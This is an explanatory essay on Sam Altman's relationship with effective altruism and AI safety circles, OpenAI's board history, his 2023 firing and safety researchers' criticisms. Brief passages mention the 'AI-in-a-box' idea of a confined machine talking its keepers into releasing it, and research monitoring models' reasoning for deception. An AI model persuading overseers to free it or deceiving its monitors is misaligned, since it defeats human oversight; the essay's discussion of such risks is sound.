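# Sam Altman, effective altruism and the AI safety community

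## How was Altman tied to AI-risk and effective altruist circles before 2023?

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor, and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He left Stanford University to start Loopt, a location-sharing app, and in 2014 took over Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. In December 2015 he, Tesla head Elon Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human ability across most mental work, "benefits all of humanity".

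In 2019 Altman became chief executive and OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's board could fire him, and it did in November 2023, though he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who fired him had ties to effective altruism. The events that put people with such ties on the board began before OpenAI existed.

### Three overlapping groups

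Effective altruism began in Britain around 2009. Its members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, that the core of the movement's thinking is expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Members also look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. William MacAskill, one of the founders, named three such problems in a 2018 talk: global health, factory farming and existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity. Rogue AI is one of these risks. Extinction would be so large a loss that even a small chance of preventing it can have a higher expected value than a certain but lesser good. However, many effective altruists care mainly about malaria nets or farm animals.

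The rationalist community is distinct from effective altruism, though some rationalists became effective altruists. It formed around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who argued early on that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It originally focused on how to reason well.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them study alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Hao describes the community as a mixture of effective altruist work and other strains of thinking about catastrophe, so a person can belong to it without any interest in effective altruism. But the community and the movement overlap heavily in funding. According to estimates Hao cites, funding for AI safety research with effective altruist backing passed $100 million in both 2021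 and 2022, after averaging less than half that per year over the previous seven years.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, the largest funder with links to the movement. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky helped found in 2007. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away most of their fortune through Good Ventures.

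### What Altman wrote in 2015

In early 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described it as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but less likely to kill everyone.

Altman argued that an AI program could harm people without malice, because most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to hand-washing, which kills bacteria even though people bear them no ill will. He also said he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs tend to reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly speed up, and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the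 danger but assume it was far off.

Altman's arguments about AI risk were not original, and he did not claim they were. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The book had brought these arguments to a wide readership.

The second post was about regulation. According to the copy in a LessWrong user's post, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked governments to track which groups were getting close to a superhuman system and to require safeguards, such as developing only on computers with no network connection. He wanted public money for groups that complied, above all for safety research. He also wrote that the first superhuman system should have built-in rules against harming humanity, but admitted that nobody knew how to write them. He doubted that the safeguards would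 stop anything beyond accidents, and pointed to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments. These experiments, which Yudkowsky had made famous, are about whether a confined machine could talk its keepers into letting it out.

Altman closed by thanking seven people for reading drafts. Several were Silicon Valley figures such as Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. The others included Karnofsky; Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), an AI researcher who later led safety work at OpenAI; and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had founded. So Altman was already showing his drafts to people from all three circles when he had no AI company to promote.

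### From regulating AI to building it

By May 2015, Altman had moved from asking governments to restrain AI to proposing to build it. In an April 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quote an email in which he told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. If it could not, he wrote, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google" to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement" and strong support for regulation.

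Some of the people who had worried longest about AI rejected that step, which a person could do while accepting everything in the two blog posts. When OpenAI launched, its founders talked about spreading AI as widely as possible so that no single company or government could monopolise it. Within a week, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the leading rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, criticised this idea with a parable in which well-meaning elites break the monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing bomb-building instructions to every household, and both hemispheres blow up.

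Altman had more success with Amodei. Farrow and Marantz report that he invited Amodei to dinner and echoed his concern that AI should go ahead only if it could be aligned. According to Amodei's private notes, Altman described the goal as a lab that would focus on safety, "maybe not right away, but as soon as it can be". Amodei joined, but by the time he left in 2020 to found a rival, Anthropic, he thought very differently of Altman. Still, his hiring shows that talk of safety could attract a researcher with other good offers.

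### The Open Philanthropy grant

Formal ties followed in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI for its general work, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasoning publicly, in a page that OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. It acknowledged that the money was the smaller part of the plan and that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

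The foundation wanted to be close to one of the few industrial labs that were leading AI research and openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London lab, fitted best. If such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A partnership would also make safety research more respectable and give its researchers somewhere to work. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

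Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly, and it listed the Slate Star Codex essay among its sources. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement and judged OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", though it thought disputes might arise.

The page ends with a disclosure of personal relationships. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy said its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the right labs rested "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on that question. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and left in 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety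 official to its board* (2026). In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed him to its own board.

Karnofsky's board seat gave him real influence, at least on paper. When Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI announced a board of four: Altman, Karnofsky, and the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Karnofsky used the position to object to the biggest change in OpenAI's early history, Altman's plan for a for-profit subsidiary. It would be a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns were limited and the nonprofit kept control. Karnofsky thought the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit's share. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to Farrow and Marantz. They cite notes from the time that record him voting against the plan. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the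 minutes recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent.

OpenAI disputes this. It told the two reporters that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and it produced the minutes. The minutes cannot settle much, because the allegation is that someone recorded the vote wrongly. That leaves the notes on one side and the employees' memories on the other. Neither side seems to deny that he had misgivings. They concerned the price the charity was getting, which is an ordinary worry for a nonprofit's director and has little to do with rogue AI.

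### Toner and McCauley

Helen Toner, an AI-policy researcher and former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. The rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage reproduced on a wiki page titled *Tasha McCauley*, traces her place on the board to the seat that came with the grant, and people in the movement generally understood her to be Karnofsky's replacement. The seat passed from one person with an Open Philanthropy background to another, but the three years of funding had run out by then, so the foundation may no longer have owned it.

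It is less clear how Tasha McCauley got her board seat, and the same blogger admitted to not knowing. She cannot have taken over Karnofsky's seat, because OpenAI's website once listed both of them as directors. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was tied to effective altruism through the charity Effective Ventures. LittleSis, a database of links between influential people and organisations, lists her among the charity's board members. Effective Ventures was the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which builds up the movement, and of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good.

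Both women had ties to effective altruist institutions, but those ties are weak evidence of how either would vote on any given question. Altman himself sat on the board that appointed them.

### Altman on Yudkowsky

Altman most strongly credited the rationalists on 3 February 2023, when he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) quotes the tweet, which said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone respectable took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

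Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky was odd, because Yudkowsky had spent years warning against building such systems. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a feature article on OpenAI, suggests that it could be read as trolling. Still, it is probably partly true. The 2015 posts show Altman using Yudkowsky's thought experiment and sending drafts to the head of Yudkowsky's institute. But the only evidence that Yudkowsky's role was "critical" is Altman's own statement, made teasingly more than seven years after the event. Whatever its size, the influence apparently did not come through personal acquaintance, since Yudkowsky tweeted in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met.

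On a podcast at around this time, though not in reply to the tweet, Yudkowsky gave a bleak account of OpenAI's founding. He recalled crying alone late at night and thinking that humanity would "not rise above". According to the quotation site Quotewise, he said the founders feared that a secret elite would get hold of AI, when the real problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing". He considered opening everything up and speeding everything along exactly the wrong ideals.

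### Shared concern or a trade?

People who know this history disagree about Altman's motives. Some think he shared the fear of AI and wanted safety-minded people around him. Others, including some rationalists, think he gave the movement a board seat in exchange for money, recruits and an endorsement that would keep a likely critic quiet.

Altman's 2015 posts are the best evidence that he was sincere. He wrote them for the public, before he had an AI company that could benefit from them, and they called for regulation of the technology industry, where he made his living. The email to Musk is weaker evidence, because Musk already feared AI and Altman wanted his support. In a 2024 lawsuit, Musk alleged that Altman had exploited that fear to get his money.

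Open Philanthropy published the terms of its exchange with OpenAI, which gained more than the $30 million. The foundation offered to improve OpenAI's connections with other groups that worried about AI risk, and a safety researcher could more easily justify joining a lab with Karnofsky on the board. Hao writes that many in OpenAI's safety camp were early adherents of effective altruism, and that the movement's online forums encouraged people to take jobs at the leading labs. It is less clear how much the money mattered. Defenders of the grant have argued that without it OpenAI would have raised money from investors sooner. Critics reply that three more years of funding greatly help a lab whose experiments might fail.

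There is little evidence that Altman planned all this to placate critics. By Open Philanthropy's account, OpenAI first approached it about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with the larger proposal. Giving critics a vote on the chief executive's job would be stronger evidence against such a plan if Altman had held that job in March 2017, but he was then a co-chair and became chief executive two years later.

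## Did effective altruism cause Altman's firing in November 2023?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, by then chief scientist, worked for the company, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, were outside directors. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but gave no examples. The four also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.

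Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. By Monday, 745 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The letter is poor evidence on whether the board was right, because the signatories had money at stake. Farrow and Marantz report that the investment firm Thrive had paused a deal that would have let many employees sell shares, and had suggested that the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned.

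Sutskever signed the letter too. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Facebook technology chief, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard.

### The case for blaming the movement

The board said almost nothing in public that week, and others offered explanations. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who helped Altman fight for his job, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". Ron Conway, an investor and ally of Altman, later complained to Farrow and Marantz about "fatalistic extremists" who took safety almost to the point of science fiction.

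Hoffman was guessing. He had called around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. Lehane was working to get Altman reinstated, so he had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed zealots over one that questioned Altman's honesty.

Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, pursued a more detailed version when Sutskever was deposed in Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025. In the partial record posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, she asked about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's link to it, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and the Amodeis' jobs at Anthropic. She was apparently implying that Toner favoured a competitor.

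Two episodes provide evidence for that beyond guilt by association. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought that doing so as an OpenAI director was "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported removing her. On the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

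The merger talks would be strong evidence of a plot if they had started before the vote, but Sutskever described no contact before then. By that Saturday the board faced an angry staff and had no permanent chief executive, which is reason enough to talk to a rival run by former colleagues. The paper did come before the firing, but it seems to have influenced the board's decision mainly through Altman's response to it.

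### What the directors accused him of

The push to remove Altman began with Sutskever, who had no known tie to effective altruism. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That changed in 2023, when directors Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. Toner told the jury in Musk's case that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

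The outside directors then asked Sutskever for screenshots, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the resulting material, describe about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with commentary. Sutskever's memo on Altman ran to 52 pages and, on the first page, accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wrote a separate memo on Brockman. He sent both in a form that would disappear and kept them from Altman because he feared Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

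McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision to fire Altman. Heath published the exchange in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Three of the six incidents were about safety reviews.

At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman said that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, which let users adapt the model to specific tasks and use it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing a required joint review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing.

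The third case came in 2023, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo. Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, had said the model did not need safety approval. When Murati asked Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

McCauley's other three incidents concerned the board. Altman had not told directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. He had been slow to add an AI safety expert to the board. And after Toner's paper appeared, he had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, he made that claim to another director. If McCauley is right that she never said it, Altman was trying to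 remove one director by misquoting another, which the directors could discover by talking to each other.

Toner added further complaints in her deposition. D'Angelo heard questions about OpenAI's start-up fund at a dinner and emailed the board, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Altman had been a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

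In April 2023 Altman had also proposed that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because D'Angelo's company had a chatbot product that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify someone. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer. She also said Altman had suggested a campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd, a Republican politician whom Altman expected to return to the board. McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner objected, and Altman dropped the idea.

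Toner had made some of these charges, including those about ChatGPT and the fund, in a podcast interview in May 2024. She also said then that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots. At the 2026 trial she said there was "no one single cause", only a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley likewise told the jury of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and of other people copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

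### How well the charges hold up

Sutskever's deposition showed that most or all of the screenshots in his memos had come from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the people they concerned. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He based this on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether the model had gone through a safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the firing "rushed" and blamed this on the board's inexperience.

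But Sutskever did not withdraw the central charge. At the trial he confirmed what he had written about lying and, according to 97.9 WEVE, said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He had little to gain from this. Heath reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when Altman was fired, and in 2025 he still had a stake and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

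Murati's testimony supported the material she had supplied. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they fired him. So someone could agree with much of the board's complaint and still think the firing was a mistake.

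Altman denied the charge under oath. *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blaming the dispute on "misunderstandings". The Mendocino Voice reports that he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. According to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), he also doubted that candour was "the full reason" and pointed out that the board had asked him to come back the next morning. The invitation suggests that the directors were less resolute than their announcement implied, but it could equally mean that they had seen what the firing was doing to the company.

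Outside court, Altman has explained the criticism by saying he was "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. That fits the complaints that he promised different things to different executives, but it explains less well why he told directors that a safety panel had approved features when it had not.

Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, told Farrow and Marantz that the board were "J.V. [junior varsity] people who've never done anything". She thought Altman was so caught up in his self-belief that he could convince himself of his shifting sales pitches, rather than a "Machiavellian villain". If she is right, he may have believed many of the false things he said. That would make him less blameworthy, but a part-time board that depended on him for information would have been misinformed either way.

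The departing directors had made an investigation a condition of leaving. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out under Taylor and Summers, the two new directors. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had found the old board was entitled to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board. OpenAI's summary, about eight hundred words long, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and said that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not been behind it.

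Taken at face value, that finding is evidence against the claim that people frightened of AI staged a coup. But WilmerHale produced no written report and briefed Taylor and Summers orally. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the investigators had spent much of their effort looking for clear criminality. One employee thought the investigators wanted to acquit Altman. Some of the lawyers defended the review as independent and comprehensive, and Taylor said the oral briefings made a written report unnecessary. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what the investigators concluded about the GPT-4 approvals or the other specific charges. The board's announcement had not accused Altman of a crime, so clearing him of one does not resolve most of the dispute.

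The trial did not settle it either. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, jurors never reached the merits. The merits concerned whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him, so even a verdict on them might not have resolved what Altman told his directors in 2022 and 2023. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

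### How much beliefs about AI mattered

OpenAI's rules let a majority of directors remove any one of them, so removing Altman from the six-member board took four votes. Toner and McCauley had two and needed Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for a year, and D'Angelo, who had his own reasons to distrust Altman. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, had no known tie to effective altruism either. But the vote would have failed if either Toner or McCauley had not supported it, and nobody can know whether directors with other backgrounds would have voted the same way.

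Altman may have helped make four votes enough to fire him. The board had spent months trying to add members, and Toner testified that Altman helped deadlock it over candidates with AI safety expertise. If he had accepted two of them, the board would have had eight members, and four votes would no longer have been a majority.

Most of the charges against Altman did not depend on effective altruist beliefs. A director of any charity could object to a chief executive who hid a financial interest or misquoted one colleague to get rid of another. The same is true of the complaint about safety reviews, which was that Altman had misreported them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board could not accept a false claim that a model needed no review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could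 prove the facts.

The argument over new directors is harder to separate from effective altruism. According to Heath, the candidates included Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked there. Altman generally proposed people with experience of commercial start-ups. Directors who expected AI to become dangerous had strong reasons to want a specialist on the board and to resent the delay.

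Fear of AI also made the board's other complaints about Altman seem more serious. The lapses over safety reviews had not caused a security crisis, and an ordinary software company might only have reprimanded him for them. But McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", and Sutskever told another director that Altman should not have "his finger on the button". Someone could hold either view without being an effective altruist. Altman himself had written about the danger in similar terms in 2015, and OpenAI had given its board a duty to humanity because of it.

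The clearest sign of how far that duty might take a director came after the firing. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed at the time, although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. Few directors of a normal company would entertain the idea. But Toner did not act on it. She came to see the choice as either "Control Z", meaning undoing the firing, or letting the company fall apart, and the board reinstated Altman.

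Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, said during the crisis that it showed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes motivated by effective altruism, and that the world should not rely on them. This gives the movement too much credit for a structure that Altman and Musk helped create. Tallinn was right that the structure was fragile, but this had little to do with anyone's motives. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but his allies controlled the money and the staff were ready to leave with him.

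## How have safety researchers described Altman, and how has he answered?

Dario Amodei lost faith in Altman years before the board did. While he worked at OpenAI, he kept private notes, which ran to more than two hundred pages according to Tech Brew, and wrote in them that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Farrow and Marantz drew on the notes for their New Yorker investigation. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger with many rationalist readers, quotes that investigation at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026) and disputes parts of it.

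Sutskever reached much the same conclusion in 2023. He and Amodei were never close, so it is unlikely that either persuaded the other.

### Amodei and the Microsoft deal

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. Amodei had argued for this promise, which insiders called the merge-and-assist clause.

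In 2019, while Altman was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave him a ranked list of safety demands. The clause was at the top, and Altman agreed to keep it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then made a colleague confirm it. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he does not remember this.

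Amodei witnessed all of that, and Altman's answer does not contradict it. But Amodei's further claim that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" is a judgement, and probably too strong. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a value-aligned rival and assist it, and it could do both without a merger, for example by halting its own project and sharing its research. The promise was also loose from the start, since OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as value-aligned and settle the details case by case.

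OpenAI nevertheless kept citing the clause as a safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists the clause among the features of OpenAI's structure that were meant to give the company good incentives. Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time to act on it arguably came in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". That seems a stretch, because the clause depends on a rival getting close to AGI first, and Altman was writing about progress in general. OpenAI may have come closest to joining a safety-minded rival in its brief talks with Anthropic after the firing. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei.

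Some months after the Microsoft deal, according to Amodei's notes, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy. Altman said he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said anything. A person briefed on the exchange told Farrow and Marantz that Altman then denied making the accusation, and that Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman says he remembers it somewhat differently and accused the two only of "political behavior". Both sides therefore agree that he accused them of something, but the more damaging detail, that he denied it within minutes, comes at least partly from someone who may not have been in the room.

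The Amodeis have also used harsher words, describing Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Hao's book, which Nolan (2025) cites in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. These are characterisations by people who now run a competitor and gain if customers and recruits distrust Altman. This interest matters less for the notes, because Amodei took them before Anthropic existed. However, he was already on one side of a quarrel, so his notes could be partial even if he was honest.

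Other early employees had doubts about Altman's motives. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, recalled executives discussing a plan to have governments, possibly including Russia's, bid against one another for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then the policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said Brockman wanted "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to pay. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

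Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Hedley was inferring Altman's motives, though the plan was abandoned just after the talk of quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that OpenAI called the plan one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz added that the company also defended itself by saying it had discussed giving the technology away rather than selling it.

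### Leike and the missing compute

Jan Leike and Sutskever led the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or processing power, here means access to specialised chips. Farrow and Marantz write that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

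Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The six said management routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not comment. Kahn's sources had seen the shortage themselves, but none is on record saying that Altman ordered it.

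Farrow and Marantz later reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

If both percentages refer to the same total, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of the compute OpenAI promised. The totals may differ, because the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has kept adding more. If the total had doubled, 1% to 2% of it would equal 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount, still at most a fifth of the pledge. The team would have received the full amount only if OpenAI's compute had grown at least tenfold in under a year.

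OpenAI has a better defence in the words "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team was getting between a fifth and two fifths of what it was owed. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI was on schedule. But OpenAI was probably not following such a schedule. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after forming it.

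Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the shortage was connected to Altman's firing. Five said it got worse afterwards. Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI by then, and he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would make it harder to see it as revenge on Sutskever.

In February 2024, many OpenAI employees first learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman hoped to raise five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval. Altman's statement might have been literally true but still misleading if he had told the safety teams about the plan without asking them to approve it.

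Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He directed this criticism at the leadership in general. He too now works for a rival, Anthropic.

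Altman thanked him. "Altman didn't take the bait," Palazzolo wrote in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. But in a longer reply, Altman and Brockman agreed that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model" and argued that OpenAI should do this by testing the models it was building, with less emphasis on theories about how to make future ones safe.

Many alignment researchers would accept that, and it might justify a smaller budget for a team that studied systems nobody had built. But it does not explain why OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its compute. The team's work was also not purely theoretical, since in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one.

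### The exit agreements

Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing OpenAI shares they had already earned. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back those shares if they criticised it publicly or acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI told staff that anyone who refused to sign would also lose the shares.

Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, the month Leike resigned. Altman wrote on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares under it and was correcting its paperwork. He also invited former employees who were worried about what they had signed to contact him.

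OpenAI may well never have enforced the clause, but it would have had no need to as long as people kept quiet. Ignorance would clear Altman of dishonesty over the terms, but it would also mean that he did not know what departing staff had to sign, even though the company relied on its staff to notice dangers. Some rationalists thought this was worse than any of Altman's boardroom manoeuvres, because OpenAI was threatening its own people.

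The agreements also make former employees' public statements harder to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported that when Sutskever left in May 2024, he endorsed Altman's leadership and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Given his memo to the directors only months earlier, this praise deserves little weight.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, told Vox more bluntly that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He was judging the leaders overall and did not cite a particular incident. By August, Fortune could list eight more departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman. Researchers also leave for better offers, so we can't tell from the list alone how many of them had lost trust in Altman.

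### The researchers who stayed

Researchers still at OpenAI have tended to defend its safety work rather than Altman's character. When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview staff working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative told them, "That's not, like, a thing." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon responded that the alignment team, which he is on, is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He said when a company dissolves a team, the reason usually has more to do with the people than with the work. He also said his colleagues worked on existential safety as much as the superalignment team had, for example by looking for deceptive behaviour in models and monitoring the models' reasoning.

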